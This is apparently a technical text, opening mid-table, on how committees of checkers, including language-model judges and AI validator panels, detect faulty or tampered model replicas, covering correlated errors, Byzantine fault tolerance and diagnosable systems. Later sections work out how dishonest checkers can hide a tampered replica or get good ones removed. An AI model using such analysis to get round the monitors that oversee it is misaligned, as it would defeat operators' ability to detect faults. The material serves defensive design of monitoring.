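| Correlation | Effective number | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
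|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 3.3% | 0.019% | 83% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 3.5% | 0.07% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 5.4 | 4.2% | 0.27% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.0% | 0.52% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 8.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% | 5% | 1.6% |

A correlation of 0.01 between checkers barely changes the effective number of checkers, but it more than triples the false alarms. Four independent checkers almost never raise false alarms on the same replica, so even a rare common cause can account for most of the cases where four do.

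A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the common cause sets off all the checkers at once. Requiring seven alarms out of seven leaves the false alarm rate at 1.5% and raises the miss rate to 61%. In this model, a replica with five alarms is 98% likely to be bad, but one with seven is only 2.5% likely, since about 150 healthy replicas set off every checker through the common cause. Real common causes rarely set off every checker. Still, an operator that sees all seven checkers fail a replica should find out what the checkers have in common before removing it.

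### The correlation floor

Let $e$ be the error rate of one checker, and $M_n$ the error rate of a majority of $n$ independent ones. The majority in the copying model errs with probability

$$\rho e + (1-\rho)M_n \ge \rho e.$$

Adding checkers reduces $M_n$ towards zero if $e$ is below one half, but it leaves $\rho e$ unchanged. The error rate therefore can't fall below 6% for misses or 1.5% for false alarms, however many checkers the operator adds. Even a thousand checkers would still flag about 150 good replicas, so the operator gains far more from reducing the correlation between checkers than from adding more of them.

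*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of infrastructure for AI agents that trade services with one another, proves the same floor. For any number of evaluators, it uses the copying model to construct a committee whose members have error rate $e$ and pairwise correlation $\rho$, and whose majority errs with probability at least $\rho e$. The size of a committee alone therefore cannot guarantee an error rate below $\rho e$.

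The proposition also has an upper bound, which comes from the variance. If $\sigma^2 = e(1-e)/n_{\text{eff}}$ is the variance of the share of wrong votes, the majority's error rate is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (1/2-e)^2}.$$

This gives 42% for the seven checkers' misses, and the figure is still near 35% with unlimited checkers. So an operator who knows only the error rate and the correlation knows rather little about the vote.

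The floor does not apply to every correlated committee. In each row of the next table, a single checker misses 20% of bad replicas and any two checkers have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number is therefore the same in every row, but the performance of a majority vote varies greatly.

| How the misses are distributed | Majority misses, 7 checkers | 101 checkers | Unlimited checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
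| All checkers copy one draw on 30% of bad replicas | 8.3% | 6% | 6% |
| Each checker misses 44% of the harder bad replicas (45% of the total) and none of the rest | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| Each checker misses 70% of the hardest bad replicas (16% of the total) and 10% of the rest | 14% | 16% | 16% |

In the second row, most checkers detect even the harder faults, so a large enough majority is nearly always right. In the third, most checkers miss the hardest faults, so adding checkers makes a wrong majority more likely on those faults. The variance formula accounts only for pairs of checkers, but the vote depends on how often four or more err together. He and Yu make the same point about approval by AI agents, where the rare cases in which many agents endorse the same bad change matter more than how the average pair behaves.

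### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence concerned N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a majority vote decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the versions without discussing the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

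Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with a carefully tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if the versions failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

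All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not always with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than independence predicts, but not that it is useless. They also cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs.

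Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered an explanation: some inputs are hard for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programs that people might write that fail on input $x$. If two programs are chosen at random, the chance that both fail on a random input is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

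The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard, so even programs written in complete isolation will usually fail together more often than that.

Two checkers that share no code or data can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to detect than others. Suppose each checker misses 5% of the easier half of faults and 35% of the harder half, and their misses are independent within each half. Each then misses 20% of all faults, and both miss 6.25%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent across all faults.

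Small differences in difficulty between inputs can have large effects. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on two inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. If failures were independent, a majority of five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under their model, it takes 17 programs to reach that failure rate.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Programs in different languages and from different agents shared failures, many of which came from hard or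 ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still cut failures to about a third. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a group of three voting by majority failed on 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs on average. An operator that trusted the formula for independent failures would therefore have expected a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

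### Language models as judges

An operator that checks answers with language models can't assume that their errors are independent, even if the models come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company and design.

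A judge model that has learned the same error as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. An operator that grades its replicas with another model from the served model's developer therefore risks missing some of their errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven model families. On one set of questions, they classified how one sentence relates to another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence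 predicts fewer than one. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the predicted 99.99%. How much people disagreed about an item explained only a small part of the shortfall from independence, which suggests that different items are hard for these models than for people.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two answers was better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, each with two prompt styles, had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as 1.4 independent judges. On the same questions, the average correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models. This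 fits Littlewood's worry that common faults may make up a larger share of the faults in better channels.

However, the effective number was a poor guide to which panel to use. Those three models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed panel of 11 leading and open-weight models reached 91.5%, despite its higher effective number of 3.8. A panel of accurate models that share errors can beat a panel of less accurate models with more varied errors. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, and the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

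Mistakes in the answer key may inflate such correlations, because all the judges that answer a wrongly keyed question correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose three judges each err independently on 5% of two-choice questions, and the key is wrong for 3% of the questions. Their measured accuracy would be 92%, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the ten open-weight judges. But those judges are much less accurate than the leading models, so the distortion should be smaller for them.

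Correlated judges can also make a chance difference look real. If ten judges compare two replicas' answers to 100 questions, the operator has 1,000 votes but only 100 questions' worth of evidence. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treated every vote as independent with one that treated each question as a single observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference. An operator should therefore use the test that counts each question once.

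Larger committees did not help in an experiment by Sun and colleagues either. They formed committees from eight small models and counted how many of 72 unsatisfactory answers each committee approved. The median was 44 or 45, whether the committees had one, three, five or seven members. Shared errors only partly explain this result. Five of the eight models individually approved more than half of the unsatisfactory answers, and a majority vote among such models would be unreliable even if their errors were independent.

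### Forcing diversity

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all versions come from the same population of programmers. If the operator instead requires different methods, the faults that are hard for one checker may be easy for another. Littlewood and Miller developed this idea for software in 1989 in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, and Littlewood later extended it to hardware. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulties of a fault for two methods, the chance that both miss it is

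$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Two different methods can together miss fewer faults than two independent ones would, because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. In the earlier example, both checkers missed 35% of the same half of faults and 5% of the other half. If the second checker's miss rates are swapped between the halves, each checker still misses 20% of faults on average, but they both miss only 1.75% of faults.

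Differences between checkers help only if they affect the errors the checkers make. Changing the programming language did not stop Ron and colleagues' programs from failing together, and changing the prompt style did not measurably change the correlation between Hossain and colleagues' judges on their main question set. Training the same judge again with a different random seed raised the effective number by only 0.11. Mixing strong and weak models worked much better, with an average correlation of 0.07 between a leading judge and an open-weight one. In a serving fleet, the most promising approach is probably to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an arithmetic test, graded questions and customers' complaints.

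*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested a design that requires a varied panel of AI validators to approve a change before an automated agent can make it to a cloud system. The design reduced approvals of unsafe changes from 18.5% with one validator to 0.3%, and it outperformed panels of similar validators. The improvement over one validator can't be attributed to diversity alone, because the design also gave some validators a veto and adjusted votes for past reliability.

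### Measuring joint errors with planted faults

An operator needs to plant faults to estimate miss rates, and it can use the same faults to measure how often checkers miss the same replica. It plants them in replicas that serve no customers. Because the operator knows which replicas it altered, it does not risk scoring the checkers against wrong labels.

1. Choose faults of several kinds and strengths, such as quantized weights, a wrong temperature, an altered system prompt or a stale cache, and plant each in some of the test replicas. Leave other replicas healthy.
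2. Run every checker on every test replica in the same period, under realistic load, without marking which replicas are faulty.
3. Record a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct report, and keep the records for bad and good replicas apart.
4. Calculate the correlation for each pair of checkers. Then count directly how often four or more err together.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 100 planted faults, and both miss nine of them. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about four faults on average, and would both miss nine or more only about 0.4% of the time. The estimated correlation is $(0.09 - 0.04)/0.16$, or 0.31.

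Joint false alarms are rare, so measuring them takes many replicas. If two checkers each have a 5% false alarm rate, they would both raise a false alarm on about five of 2,000 healthy replicas if their false alarms were independent, and on about 34 if the correlation were 0.3. Healthy replicas are plentiful, but the operator has to confirm their health using a test that doesn't share the checkers' weaknesses.

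With the records, the operator can count the errors that every possible voting rule would have made, much as Ron and colleagues did for every group of three programs. It should compare the rules on faults that it did not use to choose among them. For checkers with too little data, the operator can assume high correlation. He and Yu do this for validators from one model family, assuming a correlation of up to 1 until measurements justify a lower value.

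Instead of planting a fault, the operator can also deliberately disrupt a component that several checkers may share. For example, the operator can give the reference the wrong date, or withhold part of the telemetry from a group of healthy test replicas, and see which checkers fail together. Ordinary testing might not reveal this shared dependence for months, because the component works properly nearly all the time.

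The choice of faults affects the measured correlation. If all the planted faults are equally obvious, the checkers will seem more independent than they are, because Eckhardt and Lee's extra term comes from some faults being harder to detect than others. Faults that engineers have already used to debug the checkers are also a poor sample, so the operator should keep some faults out of debugging and add real ones from past incidents. Even then, the measurements cover only faults that somebody has thought of or already found, and checkers designed by the same people may well miss the same faults outside that set.

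## How many faulty checkers a fleet can tolerate

The errors discussed so far were unintentional. A *Byzantine checker* may report anything, including false results coordinated with other checkers, so its past error rates can't be used to predict what it will report. An operator can still calculate how many such checkers a fleet can have before the fleet's verdicts become unreliable. The calculations are simplest if honest checkers never make errors.

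### The limit for a simple vote

Suppose $n$ checkers report on a replica, $f$ of them are Byzantine, and the aggregator raises an alarm if at least $k$ call the replica unhealthy. If the replica is bad, all $n-f$ honest checkers report it, so the others cannot hide it as long as $k \le n-f$. If the replica is good, only the Byzantine checkers call it unhealthy, so they cannot frame it as long as $f < k$. Both conditions hold when

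$$f+1 \le k \le n-f,$$

and such a $k$ exists only if $n \ge 2f+1$. The honest checkers must therefore be in the majority.

Seven checkers can withstand three Byzantine ones only if the threshold for removing a replica is four alarms. With at most two Byzantine checkers, thresholds of three, four and five are all safe. Lowering the threshold makes it harder for liars to hide a bad replica but easier for them to have a good one removed, and raising it does the reverse. If a single alarm is enough, all seven checkers must lie to hide a bad replica, but any one of them can have a good replica removed. If all seven must agree, one liar can hide any bad replica.

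Late or missing reports do not change this limit. With $2f+1$ checkers, the aggregator can wait until $f+1$ reports agree. The honest checkers will eventually supply that many matching reports, and there are too few faulty checkers to supply them on their own.

The limit applies to the checkers that vote, which may be a small sample of those available. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of independently owned computers that run language models and verify one another's work. The design assumes that most of the network is honest, but a randomly chosen committee can still have a dishonest majority. If 30% of a large network is dishonest, a committee of seven has at least four dishonest members 13% of the time.

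VeriLLM therefore allows an appeal to a second random committee. Wang and colleagues argue that one appeal is enough, because verifiers do best by voting honestly when they can expect the wider network to overrule and penalise dishonest votes. This argument holds for verifiers that want to earn money, but not for an attacker willing to pay the penalty to hide one tampered replica.

### Units that test one another

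In a simple vote, the checkers examine the replica but are not examined themselves. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966; published as a paper in 1967) describes a model of computers whose parts test one another. The model has $n$ units and a fixed plan of which unit tests which. A good unit always reports the true state of the unit it tests, while a faulty unit may report either result. The task is to work out which units are faulty from the complete set of results, called the *syndrome*.

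A system is *t-diagnosable* if every syndrome that can arise reveals exactly which units are faulty, provided no more than $t$ are. The model also assumes that faults are permanent (Ahlswede and Aydinian, 2007, *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks*).

A $t$-diagnosable system needs at least $2t+1$ units. Suppose it has only $2t$, split into two groups of $t$. Each unit passes every unit it tests in its own group and fails every unit it tests in the other. If the first group is good, its reports are true and the second group's are false. If the second group is good, the reverse holds. Both explanations involve $t$ faulty units and produce the same syndrome, so nobody can tell which is right. With fewer than $2t$ units, the same argument works with smaller groups.

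If every unit tests every other, an operator can always find up to $t$ faulty units in a fleet of $2t+1$ or more. At least $t+1$ units are good, and they all pass one another. Any group whose members all pass one another must be entirely good or entirely faulty, because a good member would fail a faulty one. Such a group with $t+1$ members is too large to be entirely faulty, so the operator can trust its members and use their reports to classify the rest.

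### Five units, each testing the next two

Testing every pair of units takes a lot of work in a large system. Preparata and colleagues showed that if up to $t$ units may be faulty, each unit needs at least $t$ testers. If a unit has fewer, all of them may be faulty, leaving no reliable report on whether the unit is faulty too.

Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, proved that the two requirements, $2t+1$ units and $t$ testers for each, are also sufficient if no two units test each other. Five units arranged in a circle meet these conditions for $t=2$ if each tests the next two. Suppose units 1 and 2 are faulty and lie to protect each other:

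| Tester | Result for the next unit | Result for the one after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 2 passes | 3 fails |
| 2 (faulty) | 3 fails | 4 fails |
| 3 | 4 passes | 5 passes |
| 4 | 5 passes | 1 fails |
| 5 | 1 fails | 2 fails |

Unit 5 must be good. If it were faulty, units 3 and 4 would be faulty too, since both passed it, and that would make three faulty units when the limit is two. Because unit 5 is good, its reports show that units 1 and 2 are faulty. That reaches the limit, so units 3 and 4 are good. Counting failures would not have settled this, because units 1 and 3 have two each.

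The general proof uses a criterion that *The g-good neighbor conditional diagnosability of locally exchanged twisted cubes* (2018) credits to Dahbura and Masson. Two possible sets of faulty units always give different syndromes if and only if some unit outside both sets tests a unit that belongs to exactly one of them. Only such a tester is good whichever set is the faulty one and must report a different result in each case.

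Suppose no such test exists for two sets of at most $t$ units. Let $c$ be the number of units in both sets and $d$ the number in exactly one. Each of the $d$ units has at least $t$ testers, all of them inside the two sets. The $c$ shared units can supply at most $cd$ of these tests. The $d$ units can supply at most $d(d-1)/2$ among themselves, because no two test each other. Hence

$$td \le cd + \frac{d(d-1)}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad t \le c + \frac{d-1}{2}.$$

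But the sizes of the two sets add up to $2c+d$, which is at most $2t$, so the right-hand side is at most $t - \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is a contradiction, so the test must exist.

The ban on mutual testing matters in practice. Suppose an operator divides a fleet into groups of three whose members all test one another. Every replica has two testers, and the fleet has far more than five replicas, yet it is not 2-diagnosable. If two members of a group pass each other and fail the third, and the third fails both of them, then either the third is faulty or the other two are. The operator can't tell which, because no replica outside the group has tested any of them.

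### Replicas that test one another in a large fleet

Every replica has the model's weights, so any replica can serve as the reference for another by running the same text and comparing the results. Suppose the operator of the 10,000-replica fleet is confident that at most ten replicas are bad. If each replica tests the next ten in a circle, Hakimi and Amin's conditions hold, and the operator can identify all the bad replicas from the syndrome. This takes 100,000 tests, ten times as many as with one trusted reference. At the earlier prices, with 5,000 tokens per test, the reference passes would cost $300 to $500 per round instead of $30 to $50.

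Analysing the test results takes a manageable amount of computation. *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems* (Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal, 1994) cites an algorithm by Dahbura and Masson whose running time grows as $n^{2.5}$ for $n$ replicas, or about ten billion steps for 10,000 replicas. The operator needs only about half as many tests if it accepts a shortlist of at most $t$ suspects that may include some good replicas. A shortlist is often enough, since the operator can test the suspects more carefully before removing any.

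Fewer tests are also enough if the operator repairs the fleet in stages. Preparata and colleagues call a system *sequentially* $t$-diagnosable if, whenever between one and $t$ units are faulty, the syndrome identifies at least one of them. Suppose five units, at most two of them faulty, form a ring in which each tests only the next, and the only failure reported is unit 5 failing unit 1. If unit 1 were working, unit 5 would be faulty, and so would unit 4, which passed unit 5, and unit 3, which passed unit 4. That would be three faulty units, so unit 1 must be faulty. Unit 2 may be faulty too, because only unit 1 tested it, so the operator replaces unit 1 and tests again.

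By their formula, a ring of 10,000 replicas can always identify at least one bad replica if no more than 197 are bad. Each round takes only 10,000 tests, but finding ten bad replicas takes ten rounds in the worst case. The operator then saves no tests and leaves some bad replicas in service for longer. The operator also has to assume that no new faults appear in the meantime.

These guarantees hold even if an attacker chooses which replicas to corrupt and what they report. Random faults are easier to find. In *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors*, Thulasiraman and Su describe an algorithm that compares each of $n$ units with slightly more than $\log n$ others. Its chance of classifying every unit correctly approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

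Separate checkers that nobody tests do not meet the condition of $t$ testers per unit, even for $t=1$. The operator can still learn the state of each replica by majority vote, but it cannot identify all the faulty checkers, because a Byzantine checker that has reported correctly so far is indistinguishable from an honest one. The number of Byzantine checkers can therefore grow from one to four out of seven without any sign in the reports, until the four outvote the other three with false reports.

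### Tracing a disagreement

Suppose checker A reports that a replica is unhealthy and checker B reports that it is healthy. If the replica is unhealthy, B is faulty; otherwise A is. If at most one checker is faulty, a third checker's report shows which one it is, because the two that agree cannot both be faulty. More generally, if up to $f$ checkers may be faulty, the operator cannot tell from the reports alone which side is wrong when neither side has more than $f$ checkers.

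A *known-answer test*, whose correct result the operator already knows, can settle the dispute. The operator can ask A to examine a replica known to be good, and if A calls it unhealthy too, A is faulty. The operator can also give the disputed replica a calculation whose exact result is known. Failing such a test is strong evidence of a fault, but passing is weaker evidence of health, because a Byzantine checker that recognises the test can answer it honestly.

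*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a test of this type that ByteDance uses in training clusters. Every machine loads the same predefined weights, runs one training step on a fixed input and returns its output. The system removes any machine whose output is not correct to the last bit.

Sometimes a fault appears only when several machines work together, so a failed test doesn't identify which machine in the group is faulty. ByteDance's system finds it by rerunning the job with two different groupings. In one example with machines numbered 0 to 23, the failing group contains machines 12 to 15 in the first run and machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 in the second. Machine 13 is faulty because it is the only one in both groups.

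The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* is the usual case with silent data corruption. If machines 13 and 20 were both faulty, machine 14 would be a suspect too, because it shares a group with each of them. To trace a disagreement between a replica and a checker, an operator can likewise pair each with a different partner and see which one disagrees again.

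If the dispute is about a calculation, recomputing part of it can replace the vote. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, consider a customer that sends the same machine-learning task to several providers. A majority vote requires most of them to be honest. With a *referee* that can recompute one small step, a single honest provider is enough:

1. The providers run the task and record hashes of their intermediate results.
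2. If their final outputs differ, the referee compares the hashes to find the first operation where two providers started from the same inputs but got different outputs.
3. The referee repeats that operation and rejects any provider whose output is wrong.

The search is quick even for a long calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a version that repeatedly halves the disputed part, so about 20 rounds are enough to find one step among a million. In Verde, the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

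Honest providers must produce identical bits, or rounding differences would look like cheating. To ensure this, Arun and colleagues wrote kernels that perform additions in a fixed order, which increased the running time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 by about 60%. The method also can't detect an error if every provider returns the same wrong output, because the referee investigates only disagreements.

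### Several aggregators that must agree

A large fleet may have several entry points, each with its own aggregator that decides which replicas receive traffic. A Byzantine checker can report a replica as healthy to one aggregator and unhealthy to another. Customers at one entry point would then still reach a replica that the other aggregator had removed.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this difficulty as a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others. All loyal recipients must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one the commander sent. If messages are unsigned, tolerating $m$ traitors requires at least $3m+1$ generals.

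The problem appears with just three participants. Suppose checker C tells aggregator A that a replica is unhealthy, and aggregator B tells A that C reported it healthy. Either B is lying or C sent two different reports. A cannot tell which, so it has to act on "unhealthy" in case C is honest. If C did send B the opposite report, B has to act on "healthy" for the same reason, and the two honest aggregators disagree. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one are often misleading in this field, and they refer to a rigorous proof. They extend the result to larger groups by having each of the three participants simulate up to $m$ members of the larger group.

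A fourth participant solves the problem when one of the four sends false values. The checker reports to three aggregators, each aggregator forwards the value it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If the checker is the faulty one, all three aggregators work correctly and have the same three values, so they reach the same verdict. If an aggregator is faulty, each of the others has two correct values out of three. Repeating the exchange handles more faulty participants, but the number of messages grows quickly. Sending one value can take up to 120 messages with seven participants, two of them faulty, and 3,024 with ten participants, three of them faulty.

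If an operator has one trusted aggregator, $2f+1$ checkers are enough, rather than $3f+1$. Nobody else has to reach the same verdict, so it doesn't matter what a lying checker tells anyone else. The aggregator does have to authenticate each report, or a single Byzantine checker could submit four reports under four names and win a vote of seven. With several aggregators, $2f+1$ checkers are still enough if all the aggregators are trustworthy and can reach one another, because they can share the reports they received and apply the same rule.

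### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone verify who wrote a message, even after someone else has passed it on. With three participants, B can now forward C's signed report to A. B cannot forge C's signature, so if A sees two contradictory reports signed by C, C is the liar. A and B can then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as ignoring contradictory reports. The signed-message algorithm of Lamport and colleagues works for any number of traitors.

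Honest aggregators can agree on what a checker reported even when the signed report is false, so a verdict that depends on a vote still requires honest participants to outnumber faulty ones. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) gives two limits for signed messages: participants can consistently pass on one sender's message for any $f < n$, but reaching agreement when each starts with its own value requires $f < n/2$. Signatures therefore reduce the number of participants required from $3f+1$ to $2f+1$, the same as with one trusted aggregator.

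This reduction depends on messages arriving within a known time. If delays have no known limit, the requirement is again $3f+1$, even with signatures, as *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* (2021) notes. A participant can wait for only $n-f$ replies, because the other $f$ may never come. Two participants that each have $n-f$ replies may have only $n-2f$ senders in common. If all these senders are Byzantine, they can give each participant a different account. The signatures would eventually expose the contradiction, but perhaps only after both participants have acted. To guarantee at least one honest sender in common, $n-2f$ must be greater than $f$, so $n$ must be at least $3f+1$.

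*On Latency-Optimal Implementations of the Timestamp Object* (2026) proves the same limit for a service that puts events in order. In the proof, faulty machines reset themselves to an earlier state and then behave as if their previous messages had never existed, which signatures cannot prevent. Several systems bring the requirement back down to $2f+1$ by adding trusted components, such as a hardware counter that cannot run backwards and so would reveal a reset.

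### What the limits assume

All of these results except the referee's depend on a known limit on the number of faulty participants. The operator cannot tell from the reports when the true number exceeds that limit. If four of seven checkers coordinate false reports, they control the verdict of a majority vote.

Attackers may also compromise several checkers at once. If one administrator's account controls four of the seven, stealing that account is enough to corrupt all four. The operator should count how many checkers an attacker could corrupt through each person, password or supplier, and set $f$ to at least the largest count.

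Replicas that test one another have a similar weakness. If a faulty update reaches all 10,000, every replica may pass every other. An operator who assumes that at most ten are faulty must then wrongly conclude from these results that the whole fleet is healthy.

The limits also assume that honest checkers are right. A chip that miscalculates only when hot can pass an honest test, which breaks the condition that faults are permanent. A tampered replica can also answer one checker correctly and another wrongly, so both report honestly but disagree. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting works only if all the good processors use the same input. A fleet can meet this condition by giving every checker the same recorded answers from the replica where possible. Even then, an honest checker may miss the fault, and with three liars among seven checkers, one honest miss is enough to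 hide a bad replica.

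## How dishonest checkers distort a combined verdict

Three dishonest checkers in a vote of seven cannot hide a bad replica if all four honest checkers report it. But if each honest checker independently misses 20% of bad replicas, all four detect a given bad replica only 41% of the time. The dishonest checkers succeed the other 59% of the time, even though three is within the theoretical limit.

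An attacker can have dishonest checkers call a tampered replica healthy to keep it in service. The attacker can also have them call good replicas unhealthy, either to reduce the fleet's capacity or to steer more traffic towards a tampered replica. A rule that makes one of these attacks harder often makes the other easier.

### Lies and honest mistakes in the same vote

The table continues the example of 10,000 replicas, ten of them bad, with a rule that removes a replica after four alarms out of seven. Honest checkers each miss 20% of bad replicas and flag 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

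| Dishonest checkers | Miss rate if they always say "healthy" | False alarm rate if they always say "unhealthy" | Good replicas removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 0.019% | 2 |
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.22% | 22 |
| 2 | 26% | 2.3% | 226 |
| 3 | 59% | 19% | 1,853 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 9,990 |

With two liars that always say "healthy", at least four of the five honest checkers must raise an alarm for the vote to catch a bad replica. The chance of that is $5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5$, or 74%, so the vote misses 26% of bad replicas. A single honest checker misses only 20%, but the operator has to know which checker is honest. An operator who relied on one of the seven chosen at random would miss 43%.

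Dishonest checkers can report honestly on every replica except one, as a compromised single monitor can. The rates in the table still apply to that replica.

When two liars protect a bad replica, lowering the threshold from four alarms to three cuts the miss rate from 26% to 6%. But when they accuse a good replica, the same change raises the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 23%. Repeated testing has a similar trade-off. If honest errors are independent between rounds, a bad replica that three liars protect survives five rounds only 7% of the time. But if one verdict against a replica is enough to remove it, three liars can get a chosen good replica removed within five rounds 64% of the time.

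More checkers help only if the dishonest share is small enough. Let $\varphi$ be that share, and $m$ and $f$ the honest checkers' miss rate and false alarm rate. In a large committee, a bad replica that the liars protect sets off a share $(1-\varphi)(1-m)$ of the checkers. A good replica that they accuse sets off $\varphi + (1-\varphi)f$. A threshold can separate the two cases only if the bad replica sets off more checkers, which requires

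$$\varphi < \frac{J}{1+J}, \qquad J = 1 - m - f.$$

If honest checkers never err, $J$ is 1 and the limit is one half, the usual honest-majority requirement. With the error rates in the example, $J$ is 0.75 and the limit is 3/7, or about 43%. For a subtle fault that honest checkers miss 60% of the time, the limit is 26%. A simple majority rule tolerates a smaller share of dishonest checkers than the best threshold does, 37.5% in the example.

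### A checker with a veto

In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) simulated both kinds of lie in panels that review AI agents' software work. Each panel had five validators, and the honest ones were right 70% of the time. A validator could approve the work, warn about it or issue a "blocker", which stops the work whatever the others report. The team ran 20,000 trials for each combination of voting rule and number of dishonest validators.

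When the dishonest validators approved everything, requiring all five approvals let through the least bad work. In this simulation, one honest validator wrongly approves 14.8% of bad work, and two both wrongly approve 2.2%. Under the five-approval rule, the panel therefore let through 2.2% of bad work when three validators were dishonest and 14.8% when four were. Under majority rule, it let through 2.2% with only two dishonest validators.

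A single dishonest validator that issued blockers stopped all good work under every voting rule. In a fleet, a checker can do the same if its alarm alone is enough to remove a replica, which may be the case when checkers cover different faults.

Prifti and colleagues defend the veto by arguing that its misuse is visible, since the log records which validator stopped the work and a person can settle the dispute. This argument is fairly strong for a fleet. A checker with a veto needs a very low false alarm rate anyway, so if it normally raises one alarm per round, even ten extra stand out. The system also lets new validators report but not block until they have proved reliable. But settling disputes takes time, and the fleet has less capacity while the replicas are out of service.

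### Means, medians and breakdown points

When checkers report scores instead of votes, the damage dishonest checkers can do depends on how the aggregator combines the scores. Suppose eight honest checkers rate a replica's answers on a scale from 0 to 10 and give 6.8, 7.0, 7.1, 7.2, 7.4, 7.5, 7.7 and 7.9. Their mean is 7.3. If three dishonest checkers each give a 0, the mean of all eleven scores falls to 5.3.

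If the aggregator accepts any number, one dishonest checker can shift the mean by any amount. Changing one of $n$ scores by $\Delta$ changes the mean by $\Delta/n$, so with eleven checkers, changing one score by 1,100 points shifts the mean by 100. Rejecting scores outside the scale limits this shift, but it would not exclude the three zeros above, which are within the scale.

The median of eleven scores is the sixth in order. If all three liars report very low scores, the median is the third-lowest honest score, 7.1. If they all report very high scores, it is the sixth-lowest honest score, 7.5. Any other scores they report leave the median between these two values.

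A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. If the aggregator discards three at each end, the liars can move the result only between 7.1 and 7.5, much as with the median. If it discards two, one liar's score can remain in the average.

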